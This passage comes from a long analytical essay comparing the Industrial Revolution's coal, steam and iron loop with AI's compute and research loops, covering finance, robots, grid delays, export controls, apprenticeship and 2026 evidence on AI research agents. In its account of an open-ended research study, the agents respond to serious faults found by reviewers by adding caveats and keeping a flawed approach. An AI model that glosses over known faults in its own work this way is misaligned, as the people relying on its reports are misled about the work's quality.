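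Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with room for 1.43 gigawatts of equipment. Chips and buildings together cost about $45 billion a gigawatt, close to the $50 billion that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given as an upper figure. Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack, the company renting the buildings on Anthropic's behalf, can't pay the rent.

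Like Boulton, these suppliers take on risk so that their customers can afford to buy. But the interest rates would have been illegal in his day, when the limit was 5%. Under that limit, lenders who wanted 8.5% for the risk would have had to become partners or keep their money, and Anthropic would have expanded more slowly.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, but The Information argues that capital has become the main bottleneck. It cites a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts of demand by 2030, which could cost nearly $7 trillion to meet.

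Shares in AI and chip companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, which made the pessimistic view more plausible. A company with a lower share price raises less money by selling new shares, and its lenders may become more cautious too. The case for easy finance dates from August, before shares fell.

Lower share prices don't cancel loans that lenders have already agreed to make. The lenders financing Anthropic's chips are due to pay out around $24 billion by summer 2027, in stages as the equipment arrives. If new lending stopped at the end of 2026, it would most affect data centres due to open in late 2028 or later, so growth in compute could still look healthy for a year or two.

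The supplier guarantees are a weaker point. Broadcom and its partners want the same arrangement to support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. The first deal covers a little over one gigawatt and exposes Broadcom to at most $29 billion. Twenty gigawatts on the same terms could expose it to more than $500 billion, less whatever customers had repaid by then. Broadcom probably can't guarantee that much, so later lenders will have to rely more on the AI companies.

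Even with willing investors, OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the chip industry only while other companies still use much of the world's AI compute. Together they probably had 15 to 20% of it at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. To keep quadrupling after that, they would need world spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

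Better AI could justify some of that spending. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues a chip able to do a human software engineer's job would rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current price. Lenders would be keen to finance such a chip. But the higher rent would not produce more chips until someone had built the factories, and in the meantime developers would pay more for the compute they use in research.

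Finance did not hold back compute in 2026, when buyers were still bidding up chip rental prices. It will probably become the tighter limit around the end of the decade, or sooner if investors stay nervous, unless AI has begun to speed up the whole economy by then.

### Whether robots could build faster

Some researchers expect AI to remove this limit by doing the building itself. They call the result an *industrial explosion*, in which robots build factories that make more robots and physical output doubles in a year or less.

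*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that automated factories would make up a growing share of the economy and so raise its overall growth rate. Economic and military rivalry would push companies and countries to build these factories faster than anyone does today, and robots could work around the clock. Robots would also pay for themselves so quickly that outside investors would rush to fund more. The number of robots could then double within months. The paper also raises the more distant possibility of complex machines that copy themselves within days, as fruit flies do.

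*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast the economy could grow if it put all its output into copying itself. Binder assumes that AI can do any work a human can, including operating a robot, and that no other technology improves. A $30,000 robot working day and night in place of labour that costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. For the whole economy, he bases his estimate on the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others.

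Binder finds that an automated economy could double roughly every year. Today's economy can't do this because extra factories are useless without workers to run them, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce. An automated economy that reinvested half its output would still double every 20 months. Growth would be slower during the transition from today's economy. Electricity supply would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

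Construction time matters more as growth speeds up. *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* shows this with a simple economy that has one kind of capital. If each unit of capital produces *a* new units a year, and new capital takes *L* years to come into use, the growth rate *g* satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL)

With no delay, the economy grows at rate *a*. With a long delay, *g* depends mostly on *L*, and making the capital more productive helps surprisingly little. Solving the equation gives these doubling times:

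| Doubling time with no delay | With a 6-month delay | With a 2-year delay | With a 5-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 years | 2 years | 3.1 years |
| 5 weeks | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |

The capital in the bottom row is ten times as productive as in the top row, but with a five-year delay the economy doubles only a little over twice as fast. The steam engine at a flooded pit was limited by delay in much the same way. It replaced the coal used to make its iron within weeks, but the next mine still took years to sink.

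The case for fast growth therefore depends on robots cutting the delays. Binder's main calculation in *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Output then doubles in 9 to 14 months, depending on how hard the factories run. Some evidence suggests that builders can work this fast. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. xAI finished the first Colossus in 122 days, though it saved time by moving into an empty factory. Neither project used robot builders, so much of the usual delay must come from permits, caution and waiting for deliveries.

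Some delays have physical causes. Concrete needs time to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and engineers at a new chip factory spend months finding out why chips fail. *Part 3* accepts these delays as lower limits, but suggests that doubling times could still fall to between four and eight months with cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and other changes. That estimate is much less certain, because the figures for how much designers could cut the cost of each kind of equipment are guesses by Anthropic's Claude, not measurements.

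Readers who commented on *part 1* raised a more serious objection, doubting that anyone could double the output of the most advanced chips every year, whatever the budget, because the supply chain is so complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could compensate for long delays by building more chip factories at once. But he said that he hadn't examined the question in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden in one of his larger sectors.

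The objection is strong for AI, because the hardware loop depends on the sector in dispute. Input-output tables measure purchases in dollars, so a machine that only ASML can make looks no harder to replace than any other machine of the same price. An economy could double its steel, cars and robots every year while its most advanced chips lagged. Electricity could also limit growth. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* explains that energy is the most tightly constrained sector in Binder's model with current technology.

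Other objections are weaker. One reader asked who would buy so many goods. Governments in an arms race would, and so would companies that wanted more factories. Some jobs may be impossible to automate, but Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Governments could ban the robots, though each would worry about rivals that allowed them.

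The largest uncertainty is the starting assumption that AI can do everything a human worker can. Binder says that current systems are not close to this. Until they are able to, AI can help with construction by improving designs and schedules, which may save months, but it won't do physical work such as laying cables.

Even a full industrial explosion might not speed up the supply of chips at first. Spending on AI chips already doubles about every 16 months after inflation, which is within the range of doubling times Binder estimates for a fully automated economy. The chip industry grows this fast by drawing workers, materials and money from the much larger economy around it. Automation would mainly let that growth continue after the rest of the economy had no more to spare.

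### How slow building reaches the software loop

Construction limits the hardware loop directly, but it limits the software loop only through research compute, because developers need chips to find better training methods.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much this could matter. The paper measures AI by its *time horizon*, the number of hours a human would need for software tasks that a model completes half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while compute also grew at a steady rate.

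In their model, only research compute produces better algorithms. After a short adjustment,

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute

where λ measures how much extra compute speeds up research, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Training compute and research compute grow together, so the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute. If one halves, so does the other.

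They applied this to OpenAI's spending forecasts from 2025, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If it had to succeed 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years.

The dates already look too cautious for some kinds of work. Clark reported in an earlier issue that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to finish a task in MirrorCode, a test of how well AI can rebuild existing programs. The same task would take a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. However, a program is unusually easy to check when its correct behaviour is known in advance, and the time horizon covers a wider mix of tasks.

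The proportional link between compute and progress is also partly an assumption. Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of it by comparing larger and smaller models from two families, and found that time horizon rose with training compute roughly as they had assumed. They didn't test their assumption that research compute alone drives better algorithms, and they note that it rules out a self-sustaining software loop. If AI researchers can find better methods without more experiments, slower construction would delay software progress much less than Whitfill and colleagues predict.

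If spending on chips stopped growing, research compute would still grow for a while, though more slowly than it does now. Companies that spent the same amount every year would add chips faster than old ones wore out for some years, and each new chip would do more than the last.

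## Moving coal and moving computation

In 1795, a wagon journey of about 19 km doubled the price of coal. The files that make up an AI model can cross the world in minutes at almost no cost, and people can use the model without moving it. Distance therefore limits AI much less than it limited coal. The main exception is electricity, which data centres need in huge amounts. In parts of the United States, a new grid connection takes four years or more.

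### What it cost to carry coal

A horse could pull about five eighths of a ton on a soft road, 30 tons in a river barge and 50 tons on a broad canal, according to figures by the engineering historian A. W. Skempton in *Navigable waterways of England and Wales*. Grover reports in *The Stroudwater Canal Company and Its Role in the Mechanisation* that people in the eighteenth century commonly assumed that carrying coal ten miles (16 km) over land doubled its pithead price.

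Allen checked such costs against the price of coal in 72 English towns in the 1690s, 49 in the 1790s and 144 in 1842. Coal travelled only one way, from the pit to the customer, so the price in a town should equal the price at the pit plus the cost of the journey:

price in town = price at pit + (sea km × sea rate) + (river km × river rate) + (canal km × canal rate) + (road km × road rate)

Allen measured the route to each town and used regression to find the pit prices and transport rates that best fitted the data, with a separate allowance for London's taxes and charges. Cambridge's coal came 330 km by sea from Newcastle and then 73.5 km by river. At the 1695 rates, a ton worth 3.8 shillings at Newcastle cost almost 18 shillings in Cambridge, because the sea voyage added 10.9 shillings and the river journey 2.9. Carrying it those 73.5 km by road would have added 16.5 shillings instead of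 2.9.

The table shows Allen's rates. The last three columns give the price of coal at Midlands pits (4.2, 7.0 and 7.7 shillings a ton) divided by each rate.

| | Shillings per ton for 100 km, 1695 | 1795 | 1842 | Distance that doubled the price, 1695 | 1795 | 1842 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 22.5 | 36.6 | 19.8 | 18 km | 19 km | 39 km |
| Canal | – | – | 14.3 | – | – | 54 km |
| River | 4.0 | 10.1 | 4.6 | 100 km | 70 km | 170 km |
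| Sea | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 130 km | 280 km | 450 km |

The formula explains between 86% and 97% of the variation in prices between towns, so the general pattern is reliable. The river rates are less reliable, because the sample covers different rivers in different years. In 1842, transport over 100 km cost under 2 shillings on the Severn but 11 shillings on the Trent. Carriers' records show road rates about twice as high as Allen's, probably because the records mostly cover goods such as cloth and porcelain that needed more careful handling.

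These costs weakened the feedback from better mining. Suppose a new pump had halved the price of coal at a Midlands pit in 1795, from 7 shillings to 3.5. A customer 50 km away by road paid another 18 shillings for carriage, so the delivered price would have fallen by only 14%. This problem affected engines in distant mills but not those that drained coal mines, which burned coal on the spot.

Gloucestershire's woollen mills are an example. In 1755, bringing coal from the River Severn to the mill town of Stroud cost 7 shillings a ton in summer and 8 in winter. A canal opened in 1779, but its owners charged high tolls. The toll was 3 shillings a ton for coal passing through to the Thames, and higher for coal going only to Dudbridge, just short of Stroud. By 1838 the county's mills got 34% of their power from steam, less than half the share in Yorkshire. Grover blames the tolls more than the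 distance. The county's good water power must also have mattered.

### Canals and railways as part of the loop

The coal and iron industries helped make transport cheaper. The Duke of Bridgewater got Parliament's permission in 1759 and 1760 to build a canal from his colliery at Worsley to Manchester. Other canals followed, and coal was the main cargo on many of them. Bogart's *The Transport Revolution in Industrializing Britain* cites an estimate that output from the Lancashire coalfield more than tripled between 1773 and 1790, after the Leeds and Liverpool Canal reached it. That is a doubling time of under 11 years, although Lancashire's cotton boom would have raised demand for coal anyway.

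But the network grew slowly. UK Parliament's *Canal Acts* gives its length as about 1,400 miles in 1760 and 4,100 in 1830, a doubling time of 45 years. Each canal needed its own Act of Parliament, and landowners and rival carriers often fought the bills. The canal to Stroud needed five Acts. If a landowner and a canal company couldn't agree on a price for land, a jury set it, usually in the landowner's favour. Building could then take decades. The Canal & River Trust's *History of the Leeds & Liverpool Canal* dates the canal's completion to 1816, some 46 years after work began. Companies also built canals to different widths, so many boats couldn't travel from one to the next.

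Railways were quicker to build, and they used a lot of iron. Parliament rejected the first bill for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1825, as Grace's Guide records, and passed a second in May 1826. The line opened in 1830. By 1870 Britain had about 15,500 miles of railway. In Bogart's figures, rail freight grew 44-fold between 1840 and 1870, doubling every five and a half years, faster than coal, iron or steam power.

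*Railways* (2008), a short history of the industry, estimates that railways took 18% of the United Kingdom's pig iron between 1844 and 1851, compared with the few per cent that went into steam engines. As much as 10% of coal output went into making iron for railways, so they were probably the strongest link from iron back to coal. But they came late, and their share of iron output fell below 10% after 1852 as exports grew. That lower share understates their importance, because much of the exported iron was for foreign railways.

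In the 1840s, railways could carry a ton 100 km for as little as 7.5 shillings, so coal could travel about 100 km by rail before its price doubled. Canals had to cut their charges to compete. Bogart finds that, after inflation, moving a ton of goods by rail in 1865 cost a twentieth as much as moving it by wagon in 1700, so the cost halved about every 38 years.

Coal benefited less, since much of it already went by water. Allen estimates that carrying the coal traffic of 1842 with the methods of 1695 would have cost £17.0 million instead of £5.9 million. That implies the efficiency of coal transport took almost a century to double. Better road haulage supplied 42% of the gain, sea transport 36%, canals 16% and rivers 6%. Most of the gain came after 1795, when efficiency grew 1.7% a year, nearly as fast as in cotton. Allen accepts Clark and Jacks's finding that mining hardly became more productive,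 but points out that customers paid the delivered price, which was often several times the price at the pit.

### Copying a model and shipping a chip

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called *weights*. DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download, has 671 billion of them. At one byte each, they total 671 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transmit in about nine minutes. The code for a better training method is much smaller and can be sent in seconds.

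Most users send a request to a data centre and get back an answer, usually a few kilobytes of text, so they don't need their own copy of the model. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel 10,000 km through optical fibre and back, while a model may work on a difficult task for minutes or hours. A researcher in London can therefore run experiments in Texas with hardly any delay, whereas an eighteenth-century mill owner had to bring the coal to the mill.

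Distance still matters within a single training run, because the chips must repeatedly combine their results. If two data centres exchanged a two-byte number for each of DeepSeek-V3's weights after every training step, each exchange would take about 11 seconds over a link carrying a terabit per second. Developers can lay more fibre or exchange results less often. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023. Smaller experiments avoid the problem because they fit in one building.

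Chips have to be shipped, but they are worth so much for their weight that shipping hardly affects their price. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips weighs about 1.4 tonnes and costs roughly $3 million. Sending it by air at $10 a kilogram would cost $14,000, or about half a per cent of the price. In 1795, carting coal about 90 metres raised its price by the same proportion.

### Waiting for electricity

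Moving large amounts of electricity to a new site often requires new transmission lines, which Quartz (2026) reports take a decade to build. A large data centre may also need new substations. Engineers have to study its effect on the rest of the grid, and somebody has to decide who pays. Many parties can delay this process, as they could when canal companies went through Parliament.

In PJM, the grid that serves northern Virginia and much of the eastern United States, some large users have faced waits of more than eight years to connect, according to Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled*. The typical wait in areas with many data centres is four years, according to a Bank of America research note cited in The Energy Mag's *AI Data Centers Bypass the Grid as Interconnection Delays Hit Four Years*.

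New power plants also have to wait to connect to the grid. Carbon Direct's *AI Meets the Grid* (2026) finds that projects in the parts of PJM and the Texas grid where data centres are growing fastest have been waiting three to four years. Across the United States, the average time from requesting a connection to producing power rose from under two years in 2008 to about five in 2024, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures cited by Live in the Future.

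Companies will build less than these queues suggest. Only 19% of the power projects that joined between 2000 and 2019 were running by the end of 2024. But a developer that needs power still has to wait. With a four-year wait, OpenAI would need to have 80 times its current power on order (3⁴ − 1) to keep tripling its power every year. If construction were the only delay, it would need nine times.

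Developers are therefore looking for alternatives to grid power. The International Energy Agency reported in April 2026 that many were planning their own on-site gas power plants. Utilities are turning to gas too. S&P Global (2026) finds that proposed gas capacity in American grid queues rose by nearly 68% in a year, after rising 159% the year before, and names data centres as a main cause.

Developers can afford to pay extra for power that arrives sooner. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.8 million megawatt-hours, which would cost about $530 million at $60 each. The chips and buildings for a gigawatt cost $45 billion, or about $9 billion a year if the owner spreads the cost over five years. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total yearly cost by less than 6%, whereas doubling the price of coal could make a steam engine too expensive to run.

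A developer can also build the data centre where power is already available. Ironmasters similarly built furnaces near coal, but a household in London couldn't move to Newcastle for cheaper heating. AI users don't have to move, because the answers reach them by fibre. A long wait for power in Virginia therefore limits AI as a whole only if power is also scarce everywhere else a developer could build. That may increasingly be the case, because on-site plants need gas turbines, which also have waiting lists. Electricity would then limit AI mainly because equipment takes time to make, and less because of distance.

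### Secrecy and export controls

People can stop AI from spreading even where distance is no obstacle. Leading developers keep their best models' weights secret, along with much of how they train them. Since October 2022 the United States has also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times.

The coal trade had political barriers too. According to Allen, mine owners in north-east England used their influence in Parliament to keep Midlands coal out of London. One Act limited the coal that the Grand Junction Canal could carry to the Thames to 50,000 tons a year, when more than two million tons reached London by sea. Smugglers brought in some canal coal, and by 1804 they were openly advertising it. The owners also ran a cartel. Allen estimates that in 1842 coal for London cost 11.8 shillings a ton at Newcastle's loading docks, compared with 5.2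 at the pit. Another study he cites found that the cartel had a much smaller effect on the price.

Chips are easier to smuggle than coal because a few crates are worth millions of dollars. A company can also rent chips in another country, so controls on shipping alone leave a large gap. But smuggling enough chips for a gigawatt data centre and keeping them supplied and repaired is much harder than smuggling a few crates.

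Secrecy mostly causes a fixed delay. A rival that needs six months to rediscover each new method, or to hire somebody who knows it, stays six months behind but can progress just as fast. The delay may be even shorter. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were similarly capable and were released only a month apart, although neither xAI nor OpenAI had published its full methods. But secrecy wastes effort when several companies make the same discovery separately, so it probably slows the field somewhat.

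Chip controls are closer to the old transport costs, since they affect every chip a country tries to buy. If computing power grows 2.5× a year, a country with half as much as its rival is about nine months behind, and a country with a tenth is two and a half years behind. Those gaps stay the same if both countries' supplies grow equally fast, but widen each year if controls also slow the growth of the lagging country's supply.

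Such controls could limit a country subject to them as seriously as distance limited an inland town without a canal. They do little to slow the leading developers, which can still buy chips and copy every improvement to all their own machines, whereas carriage costs applied to the most advanced mines as well as the backward ones. Secrecy could slow a leading developer's research if fear of theft led it to keep its best model at a few guarded sites and let fewer of its staff and AI agents use it. But the developer would be choosing those restrictions, and in a close race it would be tempted to relax them.

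## Skilled artisans and copyable researchers

Training someone to put up a steam engine took years in eighteenth-century Britain, and that person could work at only one site at a time. A developer can copy a trained AI model onto as many chips as it has free, so a skill that AI has already learned can spread much faster than any craft did. By 2026 AI could do most of the engineering in AI research, but it still lacked the judgement that open-ended research needs, and it couldn't wire a data centre.

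### What the drawings left out

When John Roebuck asked his partner James Watt what most hindered engine building, Watt replied that it was "always smith-work". A drawing gave the size of a part, but workers made each part by hand and no two came out quite alike, so somebody had to file and fit the pieces until the engine ran. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) reports that poor castings were the most common reason early Watt engines performed badly. Boilermakers riveted small iron plates together and often plugged the leaks with oatmeal or dung. Even Newcomen couldn't make proper pump valves until he worked near Birmingham and got help from its metalworkers.

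Millwrights built waterwheels, windmills and the gearing that carried their power to machines. Mokyr (2021), in *‘The Holy Land of Industrialism’*, quotes a nineteenth-century engineer who said the old millwright could "turn, bore and forge" and knew arithmetic and some geometry. These skills were useful well beyond mills. More than a quarter of the 937 innovators listed by the historian Anton Howes were millwrights or similar craftsmen, and a third of all those listed invented something quite different from what they had trained to make.

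Furnace workers had knowledge that was even harder to write down. Coal varies greatly in chemistry and ash, and keeping a large furnace evenly hot for several days took long practice with the local kind. In 1740 the clockmaker Benjamin Huntsman found a way to make high-quality steel in clay crucibles. Competitors in Sheffield soon copied him, but French steelmakers couldn't match the quality consistently, despite strong encouragement from their government. Yet France had good technical books, including one from 1790 in which the engineer Gaspard de Prony published a chapter on steam engines that was better than anything in English.

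### How fast apprenticeship could supply skill

Boys usually began an apprenticeship at about 14. The Statute of Artificers of 1563 set a minimum term of seven years, although Mokyr notes that the authorities rarely enforced it strictly in the eighteenth century.

Suppose each master trains one apprentice at a time for seven years, and every apprentice then becomes a master. The number of masters would double every seven years. If half the apprentices instead leave the trade, and a tenth of the masters die or retire during each seven-year term, the number grows by only 40% per term and takes about 14 years to double.

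Steam power doubled every 11 to 14 years after 1760, and apprenticeship could have supplied engine builders at roughly that pace. Apprenticeship didn't exactly determine the pace of growth, because masters could take several apprentices and larger engines each added more horsepower. Engine builders could also hire from other trades, which may be one reason steam power grew faster when the industry was small. But apprenticeship could hardly have supported an industry that doubled every year.

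Boulton and Watt felt the shortage badly. Until 1795 the firm never had more than 18 engine erectors, who assembled engines at customers' sites, and it usually had far fewer. It trained its best engine smiths for the job. Smiths earned 12 to 15 shillings a week, while erectors usually earned 21 to 42. In 1791 Boulton begged the engineer John Rennie to lend him one worker for nine days. Rennie refused, complaining that Danish and American recruiters had taken some of his own best people. Kelly and colleagues blame such shortages for unreliable engines, late deliveries and the lack of any repair service.

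The firm responded by making engines in standard sizes, stocking spare parts and dividing the work into set steps. Mokyr describes other cases in which designers put the skill into the product, so that its users needed less. One example is the *Nautical Almanac*, a book of astronomical tables for which skilled calculators did the hard part of the mathematics in advance. With it, a sailor could work out a ship's longitude in 30 minutes instead of four hours. A printer could copy the tables for every ship in the navy, whereas training a calculator for each ship would have taken years.

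Skilled workers were probably less scarce in the economy as a whole than at Boulton and Watt. Mokyr points out that the gap between skilled and unskilled wages grew little or not at all after 1750, even though demand for skilled workers rose. If a shortage of craftsmen had held back most industries, employers would have bid up craftsmen's pay. Apprenticeship seems to have trained enough craftsmen to meet ordinary demand, while the firms with the most advanced machines ran short of them.

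### Keeping craftsmen and machines at home

Parliament tried to stop other countries from getting British skills and machinery. An Act of 1718 made it a crime to recruit craftsmen for work abroad. From 1774, further Acts banned exports of textile machinery and, later, many metalworking tools. Parliament lifted the restrictions on craftsmen in 1824 and those on machinery in 1843.

These laws show how valuable manufacturers and politicians thought the skill was. They are weaker evidence that it was scarce, since manufacturers also gained from keeping wages down and foreign competitors weak. Foreigners' willingness to pay for the skill is more convincing evidence. In 1755 John Holker, an Englishman working for the French government, advised it to pay British workers' travel costs and to look for Catholics, who would find France easier to live in. After 1815 French ironworks hired British puddlers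 at much higher wages than they paid French ones, which the French workers resented.

In 1799 the Flemish businessman Lieven Bauwens smuggled a spinning mule, a machine that spun many threads at once, out of Britain. He also took six English craftsmen, including the Manchester mechanic who had helped him get the machine. Bauwens had worked in Britain for three years and knew the cotton trade, and evidently thought the machine would be little use without people who could run it.

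### Whether skill decided where industry grew

Kelly and colleagues tested the importance of skill by comparing the 41 counties of England. They wanted to know why some counties had so many more textile workers than others by 1831. To measure skill, they used the 1851 census to find men aged 60 or over who worked as mechanics or toolmakers, and counted them by the county where they were born. Most of these men would have started their apprenticeships in the 1790s. After an adjustment for how far north each county lies, the estimated relationship was

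ln(textile share of jobs) = constant + 2.0 × ln(skill) − 6.1 × ln(wage) + 0.8 × ln(market size)

Wages here are those of farm labourers in the 1760s, and market size measures the number and income of potential customers nearby. The share of workers in textiles was about 21% higher in a county with 10% more skilled men, and about 44% lower in one with 10% higher wages. Together the variables explain about 70% of the variation between counties. Literacy, local banks and distance from a coalfield added almost no explanatory power.

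Gloucestershire fits the pattern. It led the English woollen industry in the mid-eighteenth century but had few mechanics, and West Yorkshire overtook it. The canal tolls that Grover blames for the county's slow adoption of steam may therefore be only part of the reason it fell behind.

With only 41 counties, the effect of skill could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1 to 3. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because cotton mills were already spreading in the 1790s and may have attracted or trained the mechanics. Kelly and colleagues therefore predicted each county's skill from the fees watchmakers charged apprentices between 1750 and 1780, and used only this predicted skill to explain textile jobs. The estimated effect rose to 3.2, with a wider margin of error.

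*The last crusade*, a review of the version published in 2023, doubts that this solves the problem. Fees were low where there were many masters, and whatever drew masters to a county, such as overseas trade, could also have drawn textile mills. The review also calls it odd that the estimate went up. If mills had attracted mechanics, the first estimate would have been too high and the correction should have lowered it. *The Wheels of Change* (2024) uses earlier data, counting apprentices to millwrights and similar craftsmen between 1710 and 1750. That makes it much less likely that the new mills created the skill, but an older local advantage could still explain both the skill and the mills.

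Skill and machinery probably reinforced each other. Kelly and colleagues accept that the growth of textiles trained more mechanics, and that by the 1820s Manchester led the world in developing machine tools. They also cite research linking the spread of steam engines to growth in skilled work. VoxEU's *Human capital formation during first industrial revolution* explains that this research tried to separate cause from effect by using the share of coal-bearing rock in each county to predict where people would install engines, since local skill can't affect geology.

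Robert Allen's rival explanation is that high wages and cheap coal led Britain to industrialise before other countries. In these results, mills grew up where wages were low, and distance from coal had no effect on where they grew up. But *The last crusade* points out that a comparison of English counties can't settle why Britain industrialised first. Coal may have been cheap enough almost everywhere in England, and too expensive in much of France.

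Kelly and colleagues have a better argument against Allen, which is that English labourers earned more than French ones but also did more work, so a given amount of work cost no less in France. The most skilled workers were cheaper in England, so many of them could earn more by moving to France. The two explanations can still both be partly right, because fuel prices affected which machines were worth having and skill affected who could build them.

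In metalworking, the industry in the study most relevant to the loop of coal, steam and iron, the number of mechanics had no clear effect. Metal industries grew near coal, especially in three West Midlands counties where people had worked metal since at least the sixteenth century. Kelly and colleagues think that workers there had developed a different skill, managing heat. That is plausible, given how hard the French found it to make good steel, but the statistics show only that the three counties were special. The study is therefore good evidence that skill mattered for textiles, but the evidence that it mattered for iron and steam engines comes more from the histories of particular firms.

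### Copying a trained worker

The argument that AI escapes this limit is that a developer can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow, and each copy has all of the model's skill from the start. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grows 4.6× a year, which means it doubles every five and a half months. In the calculation above, apprenticeship doubled the number of masters every 7 to 14 years, so the AI workforce is growing roughly 15 to 30 times as fast.

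A single company can go faster still by using more of the chips it already has. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June 2026 its research staff worked more hours than their AI agents did. By mid-August the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work, so agent labour per person had more than tripled in about two and a half months. Boulton could not have tripled his erectors in a summer at any wage, although the agents' running time is not the same as useful work.

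Copying also avoids the difficulty that the French had with British steel. Nobody can fully write out what a model has learned as instructions, just as furnace workers could not fully explain how to judge a fire, but copying the model's file copies the skill. Copying also spreads improvements faster. A master who found a better way to fit a valve had to show it to apprentices in person, while a developer that trains a better model can replace every copy of the old one within days.

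Copying a model doesn't add skills that the model lacks. If a model tends to abandon good ideas too early, a thousand copies will tend to do the same. A developer can give the copies different instructions and have them check one another's work, but this helps only if some of them can recognise a better answer. The case that AI research escapes the limits on coal, steam and iron therefore depends on which parts of that research a model can already do well.

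### Which research tasks AI could do in 2026

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure doesn't measure who decided what to build.

Anthropic also gives every new model the same test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

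This is a large gain in a real research skill, but the task suits AI unusually well, because Claude can change the code, time it to see at once whether the change worked, and try again. The result also doesn't mean that research goes 52 times as fast, since researchers spend much of their time on other things.

OpenAI reported a broader milestone in September 2026, saying it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks.

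The intern still needs supervision. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of researchers' use of the agents. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

The evidence on open-ended research is mixed. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude agents studied how a weak AI model could supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was 0% if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as a model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute, and they designed all the experiments themselves. But people chose the problem and the scoring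 system, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions without a score. They took the questions from two papers that human researchers had not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use and a separate budget for experiments. The human authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a submission to a leading conference.

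They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. Engineering was not the reason, as the agents surveyed earlier work, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Kirgis and co-authors had asked colleagues for predictions beforehand, and 9 of the 11 who answered the question about technical errors had expected the agents to get stuck on them.

The agents failed because they made poor decisions. They started with sensible ideas, much like those of the human authors, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. When AI reviewers found serious faults, the agents added caveats to their papers and kept the same approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a bigger budget probably wouldn't have helped.

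Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. However, the AI reviewers found many of the same faults, and a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. Stronger models released since then may do better.

The two experiments can be reconciled because Anthropic's agents always received feedback on whether their last idea had raised the score, while the agents in the other study had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer and when to give up on an idea. This evidence suggests that developers could copy an excellent researcher for work toward a measurable goal, but don't yet have one they can trust to choose the goal.

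How much this matters depends on what kind of work produces AI progress. Anthropic argues that major new ideas are rare, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up most of the work without good judgement of its own. Kirgis and colleagues say that nobody knows how much of the work at leading developers is open-ended.

AI's judgement may also be improving. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. The comparison used only moments when the researcher had chosen badly,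 so it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

### Which workers are still scarce

People with good research judgement are the scarce workers in the software loop. Anthropic suggests that choosing directions could shrink to a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5% and AI does everything else, each researcher could direct up to 20 times as much research. After that, research could grow only as fast as the supply of people with good judgement, unless AI learns to make those choices too.

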